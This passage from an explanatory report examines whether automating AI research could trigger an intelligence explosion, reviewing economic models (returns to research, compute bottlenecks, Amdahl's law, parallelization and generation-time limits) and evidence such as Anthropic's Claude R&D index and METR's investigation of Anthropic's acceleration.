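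Other omissions make the estimates too low. Most leave out improvements to a model after its main training, as well as better software for letting models use tools. They also treat a more capable researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. But a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius, in which case making AI systems cleverer would add more to research than the equation implies. Ho and Whitfill make the same point by arguing that unlimited copies of GPT-2, an early language model that could barely write a coherent page, would achieve very little. They add, however, that progress might turn out to have been slower if we measured it by intelligence instead of efficiency, which would lower r.

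Ho and Whitfill think the best remedy is to run experiments. Researchers could test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones, and measure how much of the improvement in software comes from better data. The most important tests would need as much computing power as the largest models do, so few organisations could afford them.

### How long r could stay above 1

Nobody has tested the equation at speeds close to those of an intelligence explosion. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. In the worked example, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into 19 months, which would make software infinitely good. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and they can't start on some problems until they have solved others.

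Software can't improve without limit either, because every task requires some minimum amount of computing. As Chan and colleagues accept, r must eventually fall below 1, and nobody knows how much improvement is possible before it does.

Even an accurate estimate of r from past research therefore can't settle whether there will be an explosion. If r stayed at the level in the worked example for only three doublings, software would become eight times as good in 10.6 months, instead of the 13.5 it would take at a constant pace. Outsiders might hardly notice the difference. After nine doublings, the gap would be almost two years, and progress would be more than ten times as fast as at the start. Thorstad can accept that r is above 1 today and still argue, as in his fishing pond analogy, that the easy discoveries will run out before machines are far beyond us. His opponents can agree that they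 will run out, but reply that there may be a great many left.

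## Bottlenecks from computing power, unautomated tasks and time

AI researchers need computers to run experiments, people to do whatever AI can't, and time for results to come in. If the number of AI researchers keeps doubling while one of these stays fixed, that one may hold back the whole process. Most estimates of r leave this out, because they treat progress in AI software as if it depended on research labour alone.

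### Amdahl's law

A rule from computer design called Amdahl's law shows how much difference a bottleneck makes. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies it to scientific research. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI can speed up 90 of them. Even if AI does that part instantly, the other 10 days remain, so the project is at most ten times as fast. If AI does that part 20 times as fast, it takes 4.5 days and the whole project takes 14.5, which is about 6.9 times as fast. If AI does it 1,000 times as fast, the whole project is still only about 9.9 times as fast.

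The same formula fits Yudkowsky's guess that researchers who thought 1,000 times faster would make progress only 50 times as fast. His guess implies that thinking takes up about 98 per cent of the time in AI research, and waiting for computers the other 2 per cent.

The tenfold limit assumes that AI never learns to do the slow 10 per cent, and that extra work on the fast part can't make up for a shortage of the slow part. A defender of the Singularity can dispute both assumptions. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones says that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law covers the case where the share is fixed and the bottlenecks are as strong as possible.

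### Compute for experiments

AI researchers test ideas mainly by training models, which takes compute. The more that extra thought can replace extra experiments, for example by helping researchers choose the most informative ones, the less a fixed supply of chips would hold back a growing AI workforce.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). It is the percentage by which a cost-minimising company raises its ratio of compute to researchers when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If σ is 0, the company needs the two in fixed proportions, as a taxi firm needs one driver for each car on the road. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

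The difference becomes enormous when one input grows and the other doesn't. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, research effort starts at 1, and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |

Chan and colleagues argue that a larger AI workforce could speed up progress substantially, because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were only a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of their current speed. Such a slowdown is plausible, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding researchers. When σ is 0.5 in this example, losing nine-tenths of the researchers cuts research effort by 82 per cent, yet no number of extra researchers can more than double it.

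In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what each case implies. If σ is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If σ is exactly 1, r must be higher, because only labour's share of the research effort grows. Ho and Whitfill's threshold of 3 comes from this case. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

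They estimated σ from the budgets of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to the rental price of chips. σ is high if companies use much more compute per researcher when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages.

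In the first version of their analysis, which counts raw compute, σ is 2.58, so compute and labour are strong substitutes. In the second, σ is −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The second version assumes that researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, so it counts how many experiments of that size a company can afford instead of how much compute it has. If the price of compute fell by 90% while the largest models came to need 1,000 times as much of it, a full-scale experiment would cost 100 times as much as before.

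Over the period, companies spent a smaller share of their research budgets on wages and a larger share on compute. If raw compute is what matters, this suggests that compute can substitute for labour, since companies shifted their spending towards it as it got cheaper. If near-frontier experiments are what matters, it suggests the opposite, since these were getting more expensive and companies still spent a larger share on them, presumably because their researchers couldn't do without them.

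Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. They used this assumption to calculate how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is one of the two inputs in the second version, and they admit that this version's estimate could be badly wrong. The first version has better data, but its estimate depends heavily on how the price of compute is calculated. When they calculated it differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the threshold. They call this result qualitatively similar, though a σ below the threshold makes a software-driven explosion implausible.

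### Getting more from the same chips

Researchers could get around a shortage of compute by learning from small experiments. If they can predict how a method will work in the largest models from tests a thousandth of the size, the same chips can run 1,000 times as many tests. Chan and colleagues say that researchers can already make some such predictions, and that further research might improve them. But small tests can be misleading, because some methods, such as the transformer, bring large gains only at large scale.

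A fixed improvement in prediction raises the limit on research effort but doesn't remove it. If σ is below 1, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments for progress to keep accelerating. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't be enough, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for training the largest models by the same proportion. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could also move towards methods that need less compute, or find improvements that don't require experiments.

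If none of this works and labour and experiments are complements, limited compute stops a software-driven explosion. It would only delay an explosion in which AI also designs and helps to build better chips, which would be much slower because manufacturing and construction take years.

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ. A trial could give some teams more compute and others more researchers, which would separate the effects of two inputs that have grown together at the leading companies. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to disclose how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI researchers. Without such evidence, nobody can say whether limited compute would prevent a software-driven explosion or only slow it.

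Data might also run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. Models can instead learn from their own attempts at problems when software can check the answers. This works well in AI research, where agents can make a change and quickly see whether it helped. In biology, where AI may have to wait for slow and costly experiments, a shortage of data could slow progress for much longer.

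### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Economists call a task a weak link if it limits what everyone else can achieve. Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti apply this idea to the whole economy in *Past automation and future A.I.: How weak links tame the growth explosion* (2026). AI research probably has fewer weak links than the economy as a whole, because most of it happens on computers, but a few tasks that only people can do might still limit how fast it goes.

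A bottleneck limits growth permanently only if it persists. According to Chan and colleagues, Tom Davidson and three co-authors showed this in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026). In their model, which includes research on both software and hardware, automation that advances fast enough can in principle cause explosive growth even if AI can't yet do some tasks. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they will slow everything else.

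Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for how quickly the limit rises. If AI can do a share α (alpha) of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest, research capacity can rise to at most

1 ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

times what people could achieve alone. Here σ measures how well extra work on one research task can make up for a shortage of work on another. When σ is 0, the formula gives the same limit as Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's main estimate uses 0.61, a value from an existing model of AI and the economy.

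| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 2 | 6 |
| 90 per cent | 10 | 370 |
| 99 per cent | 100 | 130,000 |

If AI keeps taking over a fixed proportion of the remaining tasks, the limit rises exponentially. So progress can accelerate even if AI never does every task, as long as the share of tasks left to humans shrinks fast enough.

### Efficiency and capability

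Tadepalli separates two ways that better AI speeds up AI research. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Doing the same task better counts as greater efficiency, because the same computers then produce more useful work.

Tadepalli makes this distinction because, like Ho and Whitfill, he doubts that any number of weak researchers could replace a brilliant one. He accepts a trade-off between number and ability only within a single task.

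An explosion needs improvements in both efficiency and capability. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks ever faster, but progress is held up by the tasks people still have to do. If only capability improves, the company spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Each must improve fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of research, and faster improvement in one can't make up for too little in the other.

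The test for efficiency uses the same ratio r, but for running models instead of training them. Tadepalli estimates that this efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research labour about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth factors gives an r of 1.07, only just above the threshold of 1.

He estimates capability from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. He uses the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. If people were doing 10 per cent of the work, one doubling would leave them with 4 per cent and two with less than 2 per cent. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold.

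To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the inputs. In 49 per cent of them, both ratios exceeded 1 and an explosion followed. Efficiency alone fell short in 37 per cent, capability alone in 7 per cent, and both in the other 7 per cent. He warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the inputs to cover the range of published estimates. His more robust finding is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of the simulations.

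On these figures, the difficulty of making AI cheaper to run is more likely to prevent an explosion than the tasks AI can't do. But the calculation assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. An expert might need only an hour to choose which research project to fund, and AI might still do this badly after learning to complete month-long programming projects. If the last tasks left to humans are short but require unusual judgment, AI could take them over much more slowly than Tadepalli's figures suggest.

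His model also leaves out the compute used for experiments, so its results don't settle Whitfill and Wu's question. Estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and he calculates that knowing the true figure would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether his model produces an explosion. Among the fifth of simulations where efficiency grew fastest, 85 per cent had an explosion, compared with none among the fifth where it grew most slowly.

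Unautomated tasks would stop an explosion if AI could never do them and other work couldn't make up for them. Otherwise, they would delay it until the share of tasks done by humans is small enough, or slow it while that share shrinks.

### Research that takes time

Some research takes time no matter how many researchers and chips a company has. Chan and colleagues think the most significant example is the training run, which can take three months or more. To reduce this delay, companies can improve one model repeatedly after its main training, or find methods that reach the same level with less training. Nobody knows how far either approach can go.

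The economist Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, explains why adding researchers can't remove the delay. Two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, but two teams that discover the same algorithm are worth little more than one team. The standard equation allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times.

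Some steps in AI experiments also have to wait for earlier ones. With more chips, a company can run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other new technology to shorten each one. It must also keep the AIs doing its research from duplicating one another's work. Copies of one model tend to share biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

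He uses "parallelization technology" to mean anything that lets more researchers work usefully at the same time, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the research workforce grows, an explosion happens as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly but still faster than AI technology in general, the explosion is slower. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

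Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Machines may be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies start with the same knowledge and can share code and results immediately. But this would be a one-time gain, and coordination problems might eventually outweigh it if the workforce kept growing. Hardly anyone has studied which of his cases applies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find out when extra agents mostly duplicate work or get in one another's way.

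### Generation time

The philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies the time between one round of improvement and the next, which he calls the generation time. A company has to finish a better system before using it to build the next one, but most models of an intelligence explosion use equations in which AI improves continuously.

Bostrom's equation for explosive growth is dI/dt = c × I², where I is intelligence. Suppose each new generation takes three months, the first machine has an intelligence of 1, and a machine of intelligence I builds a successor of intelligence I + I².

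| Months | Continuous improvement | Improvement every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Infinite | 2 |
| 6 | – | 6 |
| 9 | – | 42 |
| 12 | – | 1,806 |
| 15 | – | 3,263,442 |

If improvement is continuous, intelligence becomes infinite after three months. If it comes in steps, intelligence has only doubled by then, and it never becomes infinite, because only a limited number of generations fit into any period. Ord proves that infinite growth in a finite time requires generation times to shrink towards zero fast enough. Halving the time with each generation, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 speed-up, is fast enough. But if the nth generation takes 12/n months (12, 6, 4, 3 and so on), the total time grows without limit and intelligence never becomes infinite.

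When generation times shrink fast enough, a Singularity doesn't require large gains in each generation. Gains of the same size each time are enough, but gains that halve each time, as in Walsh's example, are not.

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a new way to print chips can take decades, and improving a model's main training can take months. An AI system can redesign the software around it within seconds, but that software is a small part of what makes the system good at research, so the gains would soon run out. He thinks it plausible that growth would speed up as AI took over the work, settle at a fast exponential rate once generation times stopped falling, and finally level off.

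A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity in Chalmers's strict sense, but not an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. In the stepwise example, intelligence rises more than three-million-fold in 15 months even though every generation takes at least three months. How much the minimum slows the explosion depends on the gain per generation, which may be far smaller than in this example.

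These results also make an explosion harder to forecast. If AI's monthly growth rate rose from 10 per cent to 20 and then 30, the standard equation would imply that AI was heading for infinity. Ord shows that growth could keep speeding up like this without ever reaching infinity. He suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

Progress could be dangerously fast even if it did not keep accelerating. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, which is the most that Amdahl's law allows when AI speeds up 90 per cent of the work. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

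## What measurements of AI doing AI research show

Ord's constant tenfold speed-up would transform the world without being an explosion, so researchers can't tell whether one is coming just by measuring how fast AI improves. They also need to know whether each improvement in AI speeds up the next one enough to overcome the growing difficulty of the work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one in which AI systems can keep accelerating AI progress without any growth in outside inputs, such as staff and training compute. Fully automating research doesn't guarantee such an acceleration. The paper uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that become infinite in a finite time, which is much closer to Chalmers's strict sense of "singularity" than to Good's sense of "intelligence explosion".

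### How strong the feedback must be

Their model is built around a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. They measure algorithms by how little compute it takes to train a model to a given standard. Acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to algorithms > 1

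Each term is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. The return to research is the ratio r, calculated here from all research inputs instead of labour alone. Cunningham and colleagues set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. When r is 1, research effort must double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles, or progress slows down. To keep progress from slowing, a 4.5-point gain must therefore make AI useful enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15 per cent per point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's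 research about 15 per cent more productive.

Nobody has measured this response directly, but Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, whereas the threshold required roughly a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

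The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. They consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, or 2 to 4 per cent per point. Researchers' labour is also only part of research effort. If it counts for a third, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent per point.

The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. Here is how it changes with some of the estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, if research effort still triples every year.

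| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18 per cent |
| 3-fold | 15 per cent |
| 3.5-fold | 13 per cent |
| 10-fold | 7 per cent |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, 9 per cent is above the threshold, which reverses the conclusion. But this combines the highest estimate of algorithmic progress with a survey result that Cunningham and colleagues distrust. The gains in METR's survey are below every threshold in the table.

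A more serious weakness is that 9 per cent is an average. If all of the gain had come from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, above the main threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, because moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests the company finds AI labour very useful, but it also means research effort is probably growing faster than the calculation assumes. If algorithmic progress doesn't speed up to match, r is below 1 and the threshold is higher than 15 per cent.

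Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process 100 times as efficient, training still needs 50.5 per cent of the original compute, so it becomes less than twice as efficient overall. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks with easily checked results, such as programming and mathematics, than on all tasks at once.

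### A threshold without measurements

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, proposes a similar test. His "recursive reproduction number" works like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic:

R = χ × a ÷ σ

Here a is how much an improvement in AI's research ability raises later research productivity. χ (chi) is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment to reach the next system. σ is how quickly research gets harder, not the elasticity of substitution. Small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

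In this model, the speed of progress is not evidence of whether R is above 1. More chips and staff can speed up research without changing R, and progress can be slow even when R is above 1. If R is 1.2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, an initial gain takes at least 1.9 years to double, which outsiders could easily mistake for ordinary progress.

Feedback can also speed up progress considerably without reaching the threshold. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R never exceeds 1, yet superintelligence arrives after 74 years instead of 96. He chose the settings to illustrate the model, so these figures aren't forecasts.

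Companies also learn from one another, which makes the threshold harder to locate. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each also gets 0.4 units of improvement from every unit the other makes. If both start with one unit, each gains 1.1 units in the next cycle. Together they are above the threshold, though either one would appear to be below it if studied alone.

Researchers could in principle measure this, for example by tracking the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks. But Burtsev acknowledges that no one has yet directly estimated the most important numbers in his model, so we can't use it to determine whether AI research has crossed the threshold.

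### How much of the research Claude does

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures about its own research. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of the company's approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives a similar figure, but The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher one.

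In September, Anthropic introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs. Epoch AI developed the scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as running from level 0, where AI plays no part, to level 5, where no human is involved. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

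Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August 2026. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at level 5. Claude's share had risen rapidly, though sources give different starting points. Mint puts it at under 1 per cent in February, and Chan and colleagues put it at 1 per cent in March. Ghaffary writes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that it was effectively nothing at the start of the year.

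The method gives some reason for caution because Anthropic relied on its own product, Claude, to judge how much Claude does. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

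Lists of research tasks are also new. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* lists more than sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5, and describes itself as a best first attempt that may have missed some tasks entirely.

Even an accurate index wouldn't show how much faster research has become. If the tasks Claude leads used to take 26 per cent of research time and now took none, Amdahl's law implies that research would be only 1.35 times as fast as before. The true figure could be higher, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because people still have to supervise the tasks it leads.

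### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code a day to the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code are a poor measure of progress. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value.

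More code also creates more work for the people who check it. The Next Web reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, and the company describes this as a case of Amdahl's law. Code that passes an automatic test also isn't always good enough to use. Chan and colleagues cite research by Parker Whitfill and others, who found that many solutions that pass SWE-bench, a standard programming test, would not be accepted into the real projects.

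METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), an assessment of an Anthropic risk report, warns that people find it difficult to say accurately how much AI helps them. It also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it can do all of that research itself.

Even if the staff's fourfold estimate were right, people would disagree about how much it would speed up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that making researchers about five times as fast would be enough. A fourfold gain would therefore leave progress far short of doubling by Anthropic's estimate but close to it by Redwood's, which is why the Redwood author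 would expect advanced AI much sooner if he believed the survey.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR avoids these problems by testing models directly to measure the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long people take, at which it succeeds half the time. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR originally combined three sets of tests to compare models of very different ability. The easiest tasks took people between 1 and 30 seconds, and people had up to eight hours for some of the hardest.

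Chan and colleagues say that in 2023 AI could complete only tasks lasting seconds, and that the best systems can now do AI research tasks that take experts hours or days. They suggest that if the recent trend continues, AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028.

That forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose AI could complete a one-day task in mid-2026. If that horizon doubled every three months, it would reach 256 working days, or about a year's work, two years later. If it doubled every seven months, as it did earlier, it would reach only about 11.

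The measurements are also least reliable for the best models. METR estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, and this requires enough tasks that are too hard for the model. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the result depends on a few long ones, and the true horizon may be longer than the test can measure. Making new tasks is slow because human experts have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

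A model with a long time horizon may still be better at some kinds of research than others. Cunningham and colleagues report that the leading models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but often fail at complex debugging. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

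The evidence on research judgment is similarly mixed. Anthropic compared Claude's choices of the next step in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the 2025 models. One automated system produced a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, although workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. But Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI had weaknesses in both taste and execution when it attempted research on its own.

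### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up AI research comes from a report METR published in November 2026. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The journalists Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic had made as much progress on benchmarks in a year as in the previous two.

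The estimate is uncertain. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives a range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, and reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. About six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model's tests and risks.

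The evidence that progress has accelerated is much stronger when unreleased models are included. As thezvi points out, people who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. The internal models make that much harder to believe. The substantial acceleration surprised METR's own researchers.

METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Its best guess is that AI was mainly responsible, but other things may also have changed within Anthropic. METR also warned that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that software can grade, or that Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gains look larger.

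Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic removed many details from the report, including the analysis of bottlenecks. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training models.

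A doubled pace doesn't establish a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's other inputs also changed. It is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. If growth in staff and compute just offset the rising difficulty of research, and AI then doubled research effort over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, the gain was about 4 per cent a point, far below the threshold of 15 per cent. Even if the whole doubling came in the last eight points, the gain would be only about 9 per cent a point.

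According to thezvi, METR found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further. This is important evidence that research has not already hit a limit. But a limit that appears only when AI does nearly all the work might not show up while people still do much of it.

### Different readings of the evidence

Chan and colleagues conclude that a software-driven intelligence explosion is possible. Chan's co-authors include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The group expects AI to automate most AI research, and perhaps all of it, within a few years. They think the gains from automation haven't reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that those from newer systems are probably approaching it.

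That judgment about the threshold is based on Cunningham and colleagues' paper, so it doesn't independently confirm their result. The argument that the gap will close depends on the rapid rise in automation, but automating a larger share of tasks doesn't necessarily speed up the work proportionately.

Sceptics read the same trends differently. Before METR's report appeared, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. He warned that one impressive result might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute that companies couldn't keep repeating. METR's report resolves this worry for Anthropic's acceleration, but doesn't show whether other companies have sped up too.

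The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* also suggests that the large jump in Claude Mythos Preview's score could be exaggerated, because Anthropic may tune its models more closely to its own benchmarks than to Epoch's. The writer Ramez Naam claimed to have adjusted for this difference and found a less impressive result, but he used Claude to do the calculation, and at least one of the scores on his graph doesn't match the published one.

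Naam estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which is also much more pessimistic than the comparison of 9 per cent with 15. However, the 9 per cent comes from the survey that Cunningham and colleagues distrust. If the real gain is 2 or 3 per cent a point, the feedback would have to be five to eight times stronger, and the two estimates largely agree. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how productive AI makes the people who use it.

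*When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. It adds that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to disclose.

Companies could settle some of these questions at modest cost. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve and what share of technical advances AI produces, in addition to the breakdown of research spending that Chan and colleagues ask for. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The answers would be rough but would help show whether a growing AI workforce can keep speeding up research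 when the supply of chips doesn't grow with it.
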